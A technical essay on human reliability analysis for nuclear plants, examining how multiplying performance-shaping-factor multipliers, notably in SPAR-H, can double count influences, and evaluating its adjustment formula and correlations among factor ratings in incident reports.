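# Interdependence and double counting among performance-shaping factors

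## How error rates are adjusted for conditions, and when multiplying them goes wrong

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people will fail at tasks on which the safety of a large technical system depends. Much of it concerns nuclear power plants, where engineers build a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, with a probability for each failure. The model includes failures by operators as well as by equipment such as pumps and valves. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a specified action in a specified situation. Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, divides the work into identifying possible errors, modelling them together with the hardware failures, and quantifying them.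 Conditions that depend on one another cause problems mostly in the quantification step.

An analyst usually begins with a nominal error rate, the error probability that a method assumes under ordinary conditions, before any adjustment. The analyst then looks for performance-shaping factors, conditions that raise or lower the chance of error, such as stress, short time, complexity or poor procedures. Each factor at a given level has a multiplier, the number by which it changes the nominal rate. Multipliers above one stand for harmful conditions, multipliers below one for helpful conditions, and a multiplier of exactly one for no effect. The usual rule is a product:

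HEP = nominal error rate × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier n

If operators' nominal error rate is one in a hundred attempts, and short time multiplies that rate by 5 and high stress by 2, the HEP for a hurried and stressed operator is 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.10. Equivalently, the logarithm of the HEP is the sum of the logarithms of the nominal rate and each multiplier.

SPAR-H, which is widely used in the US nuclear industry, has eight factors. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from the 1980s, has 38, and its analysts also judge how far each one applies. For example, a condition with a multiplier of 11 that applies to the extent of 30% enters the product as (11 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 4. A method that adds ratings can also multiply their effects on the HEP. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance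 Influencing Factors*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, class the Success Likelihood Index Methodology as additive because it sums weighted ratings. But in the equation they give, the sum determines the logarithm of the HEP, so adding to the sum multiplies the HEP.

Baweja and colleagues asked eight developers and researchers of such methods why the factors are multiplied. None offered a strong mathematical justification. They described multiplication as a historical convention, and some liked that it gives higher, more cautious estimates than addition would. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), a proposal to simulate control-room teams with language models, still describes the factors in standard methods as fixed multipliers on nominal rates.

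### Four things that go by the name of dependence

Seven of the eight people in those interviews also believed that the factors depend on one another, although most of the methods treat them as independent. This is hard to interpret because "dependence" covers several different relations. Park, Jung and Kim (2020), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, define "inter-relationship" broadly enough to include correlation, dependency, overlap and combined effects. These affect the product differently, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

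Statisticians have had to distinguish the same terms. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of hospitals assessing the health of a fetus. Hospitals with well-trained staff also tend to have clean floors, because both follow from high standards, but clean floors do not improve the diagnosis. This is *co-occurrence*, in which two conditions tend to be present together, whatever their effects on error. Conditions can also co-occur in a control room, where a fast-moving accident may both shorten the available time and alarm the crew.

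*Mediation* means that one factor affects error partly by changing another. For example, high hospital standards improve diagnosis through trained staff. In a control-room example from Park and colleagues, a complex task imposes a high workload, so an analyst who considers complexity and workload separately may count the effect of complexity twice.

Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A good ultrasound machine, for example, helps only where somebody knows how to use it. Boulesteix and colleagues stress that interaction is different from association. Factors can be strongly associated without interacting, as with trained staff and clean floors, and factors that are not associated can still interact strongly.

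Two factors have *definitional overlap* when a method's wording lets an analyst rate one circumstance under both. This cannot happen in the hospital example. Boring points out that the SPAR-H factor "stress/stressors" covers both the person's stress response and the stressors in the surroundings. A shortage of time is plausibly a stressor, but SPAR-H also has a separate factor for time.

All four can lead to *double counting*, in which one influence enters the estimate more than once, but none of them is itself double counting. Boring takes frequent co-occurrence of factors as evidence that they overlap, and hence that double counting is possible. Co-occurrence is a good reason to look for overlap, but it does not show that the product is wrong.

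### Why co-occurrence alone does no harm

The HEP describes one specified situation. If time is short and stress is high in that situation, how often the two usually occur together does not affect the answer. Multiplying gives the right answer if each multiplier was measured with the other factors held fixed and the factors do not interact on the logarithmic scale.

Co-occurrence causes problems earlier, when researchers estimate the multipliers. In an invented example, the nominal error rate is 0.01, and the true effect of having too little time is to multiply it by 5, while that of high stress is to multiply it by 2. The two conditions usually occur together.

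| Situation | Share of occasions | True error probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither condition | 40% | 0.01 |
| Short time only | 10% | 0.05 |
| High stress only | 10% | 0.02 |
| Both conditions | 40% | 0.10 |

Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of short time by comparing all the occasions that have it with all those that do not. Time is short on half of all occasions, and the average error probability there is

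(0.40 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.09.

On the other half it is

(0.40 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.02) / 0.50 = 0.012.

The apparent multiplier for short time is therefore 0.09 / 0.012 = 7.5, where the true one is 5. The same comparison for high stress gives

(0.40 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.02) / 0.50 = 0.084

with stress, and

(0.40 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.018

without it. The apparent multiplier is 4.67, where the true one is 2.

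An analyst who multiplies the two factors for a situation with both conditions gets 7.5 × 4.67 = 35, and so estimates an error rate of 0.35 when the true rate is 0.10.

Four in five of the hurried occasions were also stressful, so the 7.5 already includes much of the effect of stress, and the 4.67 includes even more of the effect of haste. Boulesteix and colleagues say that, in general, when two positively associated factors both raise the outcome, each is likely to look stronger in a model that leaves the other out. The 7.5 correctly describes how much more often operators fail on hurried occasions than on unhurried ones when stress varies as it usually does, but it is an error to combine it with a separate multiplier for stress.

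Comparing occasions with the same level of stress removes the problem. Short time raises the error probability from 0.01 to 0.05 on calm occasions and from 0.02 to 0.10 on stressful ones, a factor of 5 in both cases. If each of the four situations made up a quarter of all occasions, the crude comparison would also give 5 for short time and 2 for stress.

Epidemiologists multiply relative risks in much the same way, and they recognize that "independence" combines two assumptions. *Comparison of Methods Used to Estimate the Global Burden of Disease* (2019) distinguishes the assumption that two exposures are statistically unrelated in the population from the assumption that the relative risk of having both equals the product of their separate relative risks. Epidemiologists need both assumptions to estimate what share of a population's disease several factors jointly cause. An analyst who has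 properly measured multipliers and is assessing a single situation needs only the second.

### Mediation, and the limits of good experiments

One could respond to the 0.35 by running experiments, but whether that helps depends on why the conditions occur together. If a common cause such as a fast-moving accident produces both, a simulator study that randomly assigns either time limits or stress removes the link between them. With each condition still present half the time, the two studies give multipliers of 5 and 2.

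Suppose instead that short time itself causes stress, so that crews are stressed on 80% of hurried occasions and 20% of the others. The shares in the table stay the same. A study that assigns time limits at random, without controlling stress, finds error rates of 0.09 when time is short and 0.012 when it is not, a ratio of 7.5 again. This is the correct total effect of short time, including the part that comes through stress. A second study, which assigns stress at random while time is short on half the occasions, finds a multiplier of 2 for stress. Both studies are correct, but an analyst who multiplies their results gets 15 and an estimated error rate of 0.15, which is 50% above the true rate. The multiplier for time has to exclude the effect that comes through stress, because the multiplier for stress already includes it.

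Global health researchers correct for the double counting that arises when one risk acts partly through another. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* gives the example of fruit, which may protect partly through its fibre. It uses a table of the share of one risk's effect that passes through another to avoid overestimating the combined effect of several risks. Among the methods that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, only the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method sets out how one factor should change the rating of another. Its factor for working conditions depends on five others, and if four of the five worsen performance, the analyst should adjust the effect of working conditions in the same direction. This adjustment recognises the causal link but doesn't reduce the effects of the five factors, and if they keep their full weight, it can add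 to double counting.

Definitional overlap is simpler but harder to fix. Suppose time is short and the operator is otherwise calm, so the true HEP is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. An analyst who counts the shortage as both short time and a stressor gets 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.10. Correcting this requires clearer definitions or a rule against rating one circumstance twice. Better measurement would not help, because the multipliers of 5 and 2 are already exact.

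### Interaction depends on the scale

The last way multiplying can go wrong is that the effects don't actually multiply. Whether two factors interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on that scale, but the ratio is 2 in the first group and 1.33 in the second, so there is an interaction on the ratio scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022), if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales.

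A claim that two factors interact is incomplete unless it names the scale, as the example of time and stress shows. The two don't interact on the scale of log probability, because short time multiplies the error probability by 5 whether or not stress is high. They do interact on the scale of probability, where short time adds 0.04 when the operator is calm and 0.08 when the operator is stressed. There is also a slight interaction when odds are used (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success), because short time multiplies the odds by 5.21 without stress and 5.44 with it.

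Baweja and colleagues conclude that an additive form is appropriate if factors are independent, and that a multiplicative form may be appropriate if they are not. If "independent" means that the factors do not co-occur, this does not follow, because the effects still multiply whatever the shares in the table are. If it means that the factors do not interact on the probability scale, the first half of the conclusion is true by definition, but multiplication is only one of many forms of interaction.

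Their review of experiments matters more for practice. The results were somewhat mixed, but the studies mostly found that the effects of combined conditions add, and very rarely found a larger combined effect. Most studies covered only one or two factors. Still, if effects on error probability do add, then short time adds 0.04 to the base rate of 0.01, stress adds 0.01, and the HEP with both is 0.06. Multiplying gives 0.10, which is too high even if the multipliers are measured perfectly and nothing is rated twice. Interaction can also make the product far too low. Suppose that an operator can cope without an alarm, or without the backup indicator, but not without both. Each loss alone has a multiplier of one, so their product is also one, even though failure is nearly certain when both are lost.

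### When the estimate comes out too low

The developers who valued multiplication because it gives cautious estimates were thinking of harmful factors. Double counting a favourable factor makes the estimate too low. If good training halves a nominal error rate of 0.01, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.005. An analyst who credits the same training again under another heading gets 0.0025.

The larger example can also be run in reverse, with the hurried, stressful situation as the baseline, at 0.10, and ample time and calm as the favourable factors. The crude comparisons then give multipliers of 1/7.5 and 1/4.67, so the estimated error rate for an operator with both advantages is 0.10 / 35, or about 0.003, when the true rate is 0.01. Underestimating the error rate is the more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment, because it makes a task look more reliable than it is, here by a factor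 of more than three.

Harmful factors can also produce an underestimate if they seldom occur together. If the shares in the table are reversed, each condition occurs alone on 40% of occasions, both occur on 10%, and neither occurs on 10%. Short time then appears to multiply errors by 3.33. Stress appears to reduce them, with a multiplier of 0.86, because most of the calm occasions are hurried. The resulting estimate for both conditions together is 0.029 instead of 0.10.

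### Holding the other factors fixed

Researchers can separate the effects by estimating all the multipliers at once. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, did this by applying logistic regression to 223 records of Korean control-room crews in training simulators. The method estimates each condition's multiplier on the odds of error while holding the other conditions in the model fixed. One common task was for a supervisor to direct an operator to work a control. Supervisors omitted the direction 52 times in 845 opportunities, and a confusingly worded procedure multiplied the odds of omission by about 21.

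Most types of error were much rarer than that. Crews made 5 mistakes in 395 comparisons of plant readings, and the fitted multiplier for several faults at once was about 1.5 billion. Kim and colleagues attribute such figures to the scarcity of errors, and interpret only the models for error types with at least eight cases.

Co-occurrence makes the scarcity worse, because the effects of two factors can be separated only by looking at occasions when one is present without the other. In a thousand occasions drawn from the table, one would expect only 5 errors under short time alone and 2 under stress alone. Boulesteix and colleagues note that if a combination of factors never appears in the data, nobody can tell whether those factors interact.

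Multipliers are also hard to estimate from reports of real events. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 59 events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. The odds that operators had departed from procedure were 2.35 times as high in events that involved an interface problem as in those that did not. From this result and from simulator tasks, they argue that analysts should treat interface and procedures as one composite factor. The proposal may well be sound, but the 2.35 comes entirely from events serious enough to be reported, and estimating a multiplier also requires data on occasions when the interface was poor and the crew coped.

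## The SPAR-H method and its formula for keeping probabilities below one

Most analysts take their multipliers from a published method, such as SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), rather than fitting them to data. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues described SPAR-H in a 2005 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NUREG/CR-6883. In a 2007 paper, Boring and Blackman traced most of its multipliers to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from a 1983 handbook.

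SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis, with a nominal error rate of 0.01, and action, with a nominal rate of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the NRC's own analysts, defines diagnosis as all the thinking a task involves, down to simply deciding to act. Action is only the execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Nearly every event in the NRC's plant models involves both, so an analyst normally calculates an HEP for each and adds the two.

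The analyst rates eight factors for each part. These are the multipliers on the manual's worksheet for diagnosis during normal power operation:

| Factor | Harmful levels | Helpful levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 | High 0.5 |
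| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit: failure certain | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 | Good 0.8 |

The worksheet for actions is similar, but low training multiplies the rate by 3 instead of 10, and poor work processes by 5 instead of 2. An analyst who lacks the information to assess a factor gives it a multiplier of 1.

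The levels in the 2011 guidance match those on the worksheets, but the two differ in one figure, the effect of crediting symptom-oriented procedures. These procedures tell operators how to keep the plant safe without first working out what has gone wrong. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to credit them automatically because doing so lowers the HEP by a factor of 10, but the worksheet's multiplier of 0.5 only halves it.

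### Factors that overlap and count as independent

Gertman and colleagues concede in the manual that the eight factors "undoubtedly contain some overlap", but they treat them as independent when calculating the HEP. They also include a table of how strongly each factor influences the others, and a path diagram that shows the influences as arrows. The strongest are the effect of available time on stress and the effect of complexity on available time. None of this enters the arithmetic. An analyst who rates time as barely adequate and stress as high multiplies the nominal rate by 10 and by 2, whether or not the haste caused the stress. (Ratings of real incidents, which a later section takes up, turned out to be correlated as well.)

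Complexity affects the time rating partly by definition, because SPAR-H compares the time available with the time the task requires. Time is barely adequate if the two are equal and nominal if there is a small margin. A more complex task usually takes longer, so if the available time stays the same, greater complexity can change the time rating from nominal to barely adequate. The analyst may then rate complexity as harmful too. For an action that is highly complex and therefore leaves barely enough time, this gives an error probability of 0.001 × 10 × 5 = 0.05. Rating time alone gives 0.01, and rating complexity alone gives 0.005.

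Whaley and colleagues use a nearly identical case as their example of double counting. They tell the analyst to rate only the "primary performance driver" as harmful. That driver is time if the main difficulty is that the crew has five minutes to act, and complexity if the main difficulty is that the crew faces several malfunctions, several procedures and faulty indications at once. The analyst should rate both as harmful only if each would be a problem on its own.

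The rule prevents the estimate of 0.05, but the analyst must still choose between two answers that differ by a factor of two, and the guidance offers only such examples for deciding which factor is primary. The rule also allows the two factors to have opposite effects. A highly complex diagnosis with extra time gets 0.01 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.005, half the nominal rate. That may be right for some tasks, but it means that a crew with a hard problem and extra time is rated as more reliable than a crew with an ordinary problem and ordinary time.

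The instructions for time and stress are harder to follow. Whaley and colleagues say that the factor for available time excludes the pressure operators feel, and that analysts should consider both actual and perceived time pressure when rating stress, because both cause stress. But in the section on stress, they say that if the analyst has already accounted for time constraints under available time, the effect of those constraints on the stress rating "should be minimized". Two careful analysts could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 2, or 5 if the stress is extreme, because one includes the effect of time pressure in the stress factor and the other leaves most of it out.

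Neither instruction can be fully right while the multiplier for time stays the same. In the previous section's invented example, where short time caused stress, short time multiplied errors by 7.5 in total and by 5 with stress held fixed. An analyst who rates only time needs the total effect, while one who rates both time and stress needs the smaller number. Analysts using SPAR-H apply the same multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time in both cases. If the 10 was meant to hold stress fixed, following the rule about primary drivers makes the estimate too low.

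The advice for other pairs is simpler. A situation that is easy for an experienced crew may be complex for a poorly trained one, so an analyst who rates training as low should leave the effects of poor training out of the complexity rating. If a procedure doesn't match the equipment, the analyst should record the mismatch under procedures, not ergonomics. These rules for sorting circumstances into factors address definitional overlap more directly than any adjustment to the final number could.

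### The adjustment formula

The multipliers can easily push the HEP above one. If every factor on the diagnosis worksheet is at its worst level short of certain failure, the product of the multipliers is 62.5 million and the HEP is 625,000. Much milder ratings can also give an HEP above one. Barely adequate time, a poor interface, high stress and moderate complexity have multipliers of 10, 10, 2 and 2, which raise the nominal HEP of 0.01 to 4.

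The manual therefore has a different formula for cases in which three or more factors are harmful. With *N* for the nominal error rate and *C* for the product of all the multipliers, it is

HEP = *N* × *C* / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1).

The manual's example uses the same numbers as above, *C* = 400 and *N* = 0.01. The plain product is 4.0. The formula gives 4 / (0.01 × 399 + 1) = 4 / 4.99 = 0.80, which the manual prints as 0.81.

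The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning, which appears when one works out the odds of failure. The probability of success is one minus the HEP:

1 − HEP = (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1 − *N* × *C*) / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1) = (1 − *N*) / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1).

Dividing the HEP by this cancels the denominator:

HEP / (1 − HEP) = *C* × *N* / (1 − *N*).

The right-hand side is *C* times the nominal odds, so the formula multiplies the odds of failure by *C*, whereas the ordinary rule multiplies the probability by *C*. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 400 gives odds of 4.04, which is a probability of 4.04 / 5.04 = 0.80. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below one, however many harmful factors are present. Even the combination with a plain product of 625,000 gives 0.999998.

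Kim and colleagues estimated their multipliers on this scale. Gertman and colleagues also mention the Rasch model from educational testing, which works with log odds, but the SPAR-H multipliers were not estimated on that scale. The manual uses one set of numbers for both rules, so "10" for barely adequate time multiplies the probability by ten when one or two factors are harmful, and the odds by ten when three are.

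For rare errors the two meanings are almost the same, and for common ones they are far apart:

| Product of multipliers | Diagnosis, plain product | Diagnosis, adjusted | Action, plain product | Action, adjusted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.0196 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Gertman and colleagues report a simulation in which 27% of the estimates reached 1 without the adjustment and 12% did with it. The formula cannot return exactly 1 from a nominal rate below 1, so the remaining cases presumably come from outside it. A rating of inadequate time or an unfit operator sets the failure probability to 1 regardless of the other ratings, and with only one or two harmful factors the plain product can reach 1. The simulation shows that the adjustment leaves fewer estimates tied at 1, which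 helps when analysts need to rank events. It does not show whether the method avoids double counting, since an estimate can stay below 1 and still count the same influence twice.

The sum of the diagnosis and action HEPs can also exceed one, and Whaley and colleagues point out that the 2005 manual places no limit on it. When the sum approaches or exceeds one, they subtract the product of the two HEPs. A diagnosis HEP of 0.8 and an action HEP of 0.3 then give 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86 instead of 1.1. This result is exact if the two failures are independent given the conditions, so the method assumes independence a second time here.

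### Why the formula doesn't remove double counting

In one passage of the manual, Gertman and colleagues present the adjustment as a way to reduce double counting. Elsewhere in it, they say that the adjustment does not rest on any theory of whether the factors overlap. The abstract of a conference paper with the same title as the manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, repeats the first account, describing an adjustment factor "to reduce double counting of influencing factors shared by PSFs" (performance-shaping factors).

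The second account is accurate, because the formula has only two inputs, the nominal rate and the product of the multipliers. Two analyses with the same nominal rate might both rate time as barely adequate, complexity as moderate and stress as high, which gives a product of 40. In the first, the stress comes from a threat to the plant that is unrelated to the time available. In the second, it comes only from the shortage of time, which the analyst has already counted. The formula gives the same HEP for both, but a correction for double counting would have to lower only the second.

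If the analyst has counted the shortage of time twice and the correct product is 20, the correct HEP for an action is 0.02. Rating stress as well brings the number of harmful factors to three, so the formula applies and gives 0.04 / 1.039 = 0.0385. Double counting almost doubles the estimate, and the adjustment lowers it by less than 4%. For a diagnosis, the correct HEP is 0.20, the plain product with stress is 0.40, and the adjusted figure is 0.29, so the formula appears to remove about half of the excess. But if the stress had a separate cause and the multipliers act on probabilities, the correct answer was 0.40, and the formula still reduces it to 0.29.

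The size of the reduction depends only on how large the estimate already is. It is greatest for tasks the crew will probably fail anyway, and negligible for rare errors, where an analyst is least likely to notice that an estimate is twice what it should be. There is no reduction on the odds scale, where a spurious multiplier of 2 exactly doubles the odds of failure, whatever the other factors are.

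Another possible defense of the adjustment is that conditions act on the odds. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the fact that probabilities cannot exceed one. But it concerns how factors interact on the probability scale, and it would be just as plausible for eight factors that had nothing in common. It also gives no reason to wait for a third harmful factor before using the formula.

### The jump at three factors

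Because the manual changes formulas at three harmful factors, making a situation worse can lower the estimate. Take a diagnosis with barely adequate time and a crew with little training, for which the multipliers are 10 and 10. There are two harmful factors, so the ordinary rule applies:

0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.0.

Failure is certain. Now add high stress, with a multiplier of 2. There are three harmful factors and the product is 200, so the adjusted formula applies:

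0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67.

With stress added, the hurried, untrained crew has a calculated one-in-three chance of getting the diagnosis right, which would imply that stress improves its performance. If the analyst had added stress by counting the shortage of time again, the double counting would have lowered the estimated probability of error, whereas double counting a harmful condition usually raises it.

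A third harmful factor can also lower estimates that are below 1. If two harmful factors give an estimate *p*, a third with multiplier *m* changes it to *m* × *p* / (*m* × *p* + 1 − *N*). For a diagnosis, a third factor with a multiplier of 2 lowers any estimate above about 0.5, and one with a multiplier of 5 lowers any estimate above about 0.8. Below those points the third factor raises the estimate, sometimes only slightly. For example, multipliers of 10 and 5 give 0.50, and adding a multiplier of 2 raises this to 0.5025.

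Such high estimates are unusual. Whaley and colleagues expect HEPs for operators' actions after an accident has begun to lie typically between 0.1 and 0.0001, and in that range the change of formula does little harm. They also changed the condition for using the formula, so that an analyst applies it when several factors are harmful and the plain product exceeds 1. They present the formula only as a way to keep the HEP within bounds, and deal with double counting separately, through the advice on rating the primary driver.

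The change moves the jump but does not remove it. Multipliers of 10 and 10 still give exactly 1.0, so the formula does not apply, and adding a third multiplier of 2 still lowers the estimate to 0.67. New drops also appear among combinations of three or more factors. An incomplete procedure, high stress and moderate complexity have multipliers of 20, 2 and 2, so the plain product for a diagnosis is 0.80, which the 2011 rule leaves unchanged. If work processes are also poor, the plain product is 1.6 and the formula reduces it to 0.62. The 2005 rule gives 0.45 and 0.62 for the same two situations, so in this case the older rule correctly assigns the higher probability to the worse situation.

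The choice of document can affect the result more than one of the ratings does. With identical judgements about the procedure, stress and complexity, an analyst who follows the manual reports an HEP of 0.45, while one who follows the later guidance reports 0.80. Using the formula for every combination would remove both jumps, because the HEP would then rise steadily with the product of the multipliers. Ordinary estimates would hardly change; for example, a single multiplier of 2 would raise a diagnosis rate of 0.01 to 0.0198 instead of 0.02. A newer NRC method instead adds the weights of most factors.

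### Favourable factors and the lower limit

The adjustment applies only to harmful factors, so it does not correct for an analyst counting a favourable influence twice. SPAR-H's favourable multipliers for time are particularly strong. Expansive time lowers the diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 0.0001, and an obvious diagnosis lowers it again to 0.00001. The two can overlap because an obvious diagnosis takes little time, which makes the time available more likely to be a large multiple of the time required. An analyst may therefore credit one clear set of alarms under both headings. If the correct HEP was 0.0001, the estimate is then ten times too low. Using the odds formula would make almost no difference, because odds and probability are practically equal at such low values.

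Whaley and colleagues suggest 0.00001 as the lowest value for a single HEP, because people can fail for many improbable reasons that no analyst models. By their figures, for example, men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. That risk has no noticeable effect on an HEP of 0.01 but would greatly change one of 0.000001. The double-counted diagnosis has an HEP of exactly 0.00001, so the limit does not correct its tenfold error.

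## Correlated factor ratings in 82 nuclear incident reports

If the SPAR-H factors overlap or cause one another, analysts' ratings of them should rise and fall together. Boring checked this in SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports that US nuclear plants had submitted to the NRC. The reports documented 651 subtasks, and the analyses rated diagnosis and action separately. For each pair of factors, Boring calculated a Spearman rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the ratings on both factors put the subtasks in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

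In the table, the correlations for diagnosis are below the diagonal and those for action are above it.

| | Time | Stress | Complexity | Training | Procedures | Interface | Fitness | Work processes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time | | .50 | .38 | .31 | .05 | .10 | .20 | .00 |
| Stress | .67 | | .35 | .21 | −.01 | .04 | .29 | .13 |
| Complexity | −.02 | .15 | | .32 | .12 | .08 | .22 | .16 |
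| Training | −.03 | .06 | .21 | | .08 | .08 | .17 | .20 |
| Procedures | −.07 | .01 | .25 | .28 | | .29 | .12 | .35 |
| Interface | .01 | .06 | −.05 | .20 | .09 | | .27 | .12 |
| Fitness | −.03 | .03 | −.03 | .18 | .09 | .44 | | .15 |
| Work processes | −.06 | .00 | .24 | .55 | .36 | .15 | .10 | |

Time and stress have the highest correlation for both diagnosis (.67) and action (.50). Time, stress and complexity are moderately correlated with one another for action, but for diagnosis, complexity has almost no relation to time (−.02) and only a weak one to stress (.15). These data only partly support the common claim that short time, stress and complexity all vary together.

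With 651 subtasks, even a correlation of .08 is statistically significant, so Boring disregards correlations up to .20. The subtasks are also not independent observations, because each report contains about eight of them, and subtasks from one incident share a plant and often a crew and an emergency. If each report counted only once, a correlation would have to reach about .22 to be significant.

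Correlations exceed .20 for eight of the 28 pairs of factors in diagnosis and eleven in action. Boring sorts the factors into two groups, with time, stress, complexity, training and fitness in one and procedures, interface and work processes in the other. This grouping fits the action ratings well, since ten of the eleven correlations are between factors in the same group. It fits the diagnosis ratings poorly, since five of the eight are between factors in different groups, including training with work processes (.55) and fitness with interface (.44). Boring acknowledges that the action ratings support the grouping best.

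### What a correlation between ratings can mean

Boring takes these correlations as support for the concern about double counting. But a correlation of .67 between time and stress could arise in two ways, with opposite implications for the HEP.

Suppose that time is short in 20% of subtasks, that something unrelated to time causes stress in 20%, and that the two are independent. If analysts also rate every shortage of time as stress, they will rate stress as high in 36% of subtasks, and the two ratings will have a correlation of .67. Here the overlapping definitions produce the whole correlation, and analysts double count whenever time is short and nothing else is causing stress. However, fast-moving accidents might both leave crews little time and cause them real stress. The ratings could then have the same correlation without double counting, and multiplying would be correct if the multipliers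 were properly measured.

How the reports were written could also create correlations. Boring warns that the plants were not required to describe human performance in detail, and calls the results an example rather than a definitive account. Because analysts leave a factor at 1 when they lack information, a detailed report may lead to several harmful ratings and a brief one to none, even if conditions were equally bad in both incidents. Harmful ratings would then tend to appear together.

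A low correlation is also hard to interpret. Complex tasks usually take longer, so one would expect the complexity and time ratings to be correlated. The correlation of −.02 for diagnosis may mean that this effect is small, or that analysts avoided double counting by rating a hard, slow diagnosis under only one of the two factors.

Another difficulty is that the data include only incidents that plants reported. Suppose that short time and stress are unrelated in ordinary work and each is present half the time. The error probability is 0.01 with neither, 0.05 with short time alone and 0.02 with stress alone. If the effects multiply, the probability with both is 0.10, and the two conditions are also unrelated among the errors. If the effects add, the probability with both is 0.06, and the conditions have a correlation of −.10 among the errors. Correlations in a collection of failures depend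 both on how often conditions coincide and on how their effects combine, and separating the two requires data on ordinary work. Boring's correlations do not compare how often crews failed under different combinations of conditions, so they provide no direct evidence about combined effects.

### Korean event reports with and without operator errors

Park and colleagues similarly analyzed 222 unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety-system activations in South Korea from 2002 to 2017. Operator errors contributed to 64 of them. For each of the eight SPAR-H factors, the researchers recorded a 1 if the factor had contributed to a human error according to the report, and a 0 otherwise. Procedures contributed in 47 of the 64 events and training in 40, but stress in only 11 and time in 10.

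The reported correlations are mostly higher than Boring's, with .651 for time and stress and .646 for procedures and training. However, these figures are possible only if the calculation includes all 222 events. In 158 of those events, there was no operator error for a factor to contribute to, so all eight factors score 0. These shared zeros make the factors look related.

The published counts and coefficients are enough to calculate the correlations for the 64 events with errors. For example, procedures and training must have contributed together in 31 events. If they were unrelated, the expected number would be 47 × 40 / 64 = 29.4 events, so the correlation is only .12.

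The table compares these results with Boring's and with Pearson correlations from Chinese event reports. *Assessment of Dependent Performance Shaping Factors in SPAR-H* (Su, Shang and colleagues, 2023) took these from an earlier study, which collected 219 reports from 2007 to 2017. Of those reports, 89 involved human error.

| Pair of factors | US, diagnosis | US, action | Korea, all 222 events | Korea, 64 events with errors | China |
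|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time and stress | .67 | .50 | .65 | .60 | .37 |
| Stress and complexity | .15 | .35 | .59 | .52 | .68 |
| Time and complexity | −.02 | .38 | .52 | .45 | .23 |
| Procedures and training | .28 | .08 | .65 | .12 | −.16 |
| Procedures and work processes | .36 | .35 | .60 | .18 | −.32 |
| Procedures and interface | .09 | .29 | .37 | −.14 | .31 |

Time and stress are clearly correlated in every column, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but overlapping definitions could produce this correlation in all three countries. The correlations between procedures and other factors vary much more, and some change sign. A correction based on one country's correlations might therefore not suit another country's plants.

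### A simulator experiment with six crews

Park and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which six three-operator crews worked through six accident scenarios in a simulator with a digital control room. Three crews were licensed for that type of plant and three for other types. The scenarios determined task complexity. Operators rated their workload, which the researchers treat as equivalent to stress in SPAR-H.

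Workload was almost unrelated to available time (.053) and to complexity (.131). This is quite different from the event reports, but the experiment hardly tested the effect of time pressure, since time was sufficient in 18 of the 36 runs, nominal in 17 and insufficient in only one. Workload was more closely related to the number of extra tasks operators had to do to find information on their screens (.507).

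The experiment also measured error rates, which the incident data did not include. Park and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups variables that vary together, to combine five factors into two scores. They fitted an equation that predicts the error rate from these scores. Its predictions correlated with the observed rates at .530, whereas the product of SPAR-H multipliers correlated with them at .085, which is not statistically significant.

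The comparison gives the grouped scores an advantage. The researchers fitted the equation to the same 36 runs on which they judged it, whereas nobody had fitted the SPAR-H multipliers to those runs. The SPAR-H product also included only training, complexity and time, while the scores included workload and operators' awareness of the situation. The .085 is still a poor result for SPAR-H. A fair test of the grouping would be to predict the error rates of crews whose data were not used to fit the equation.

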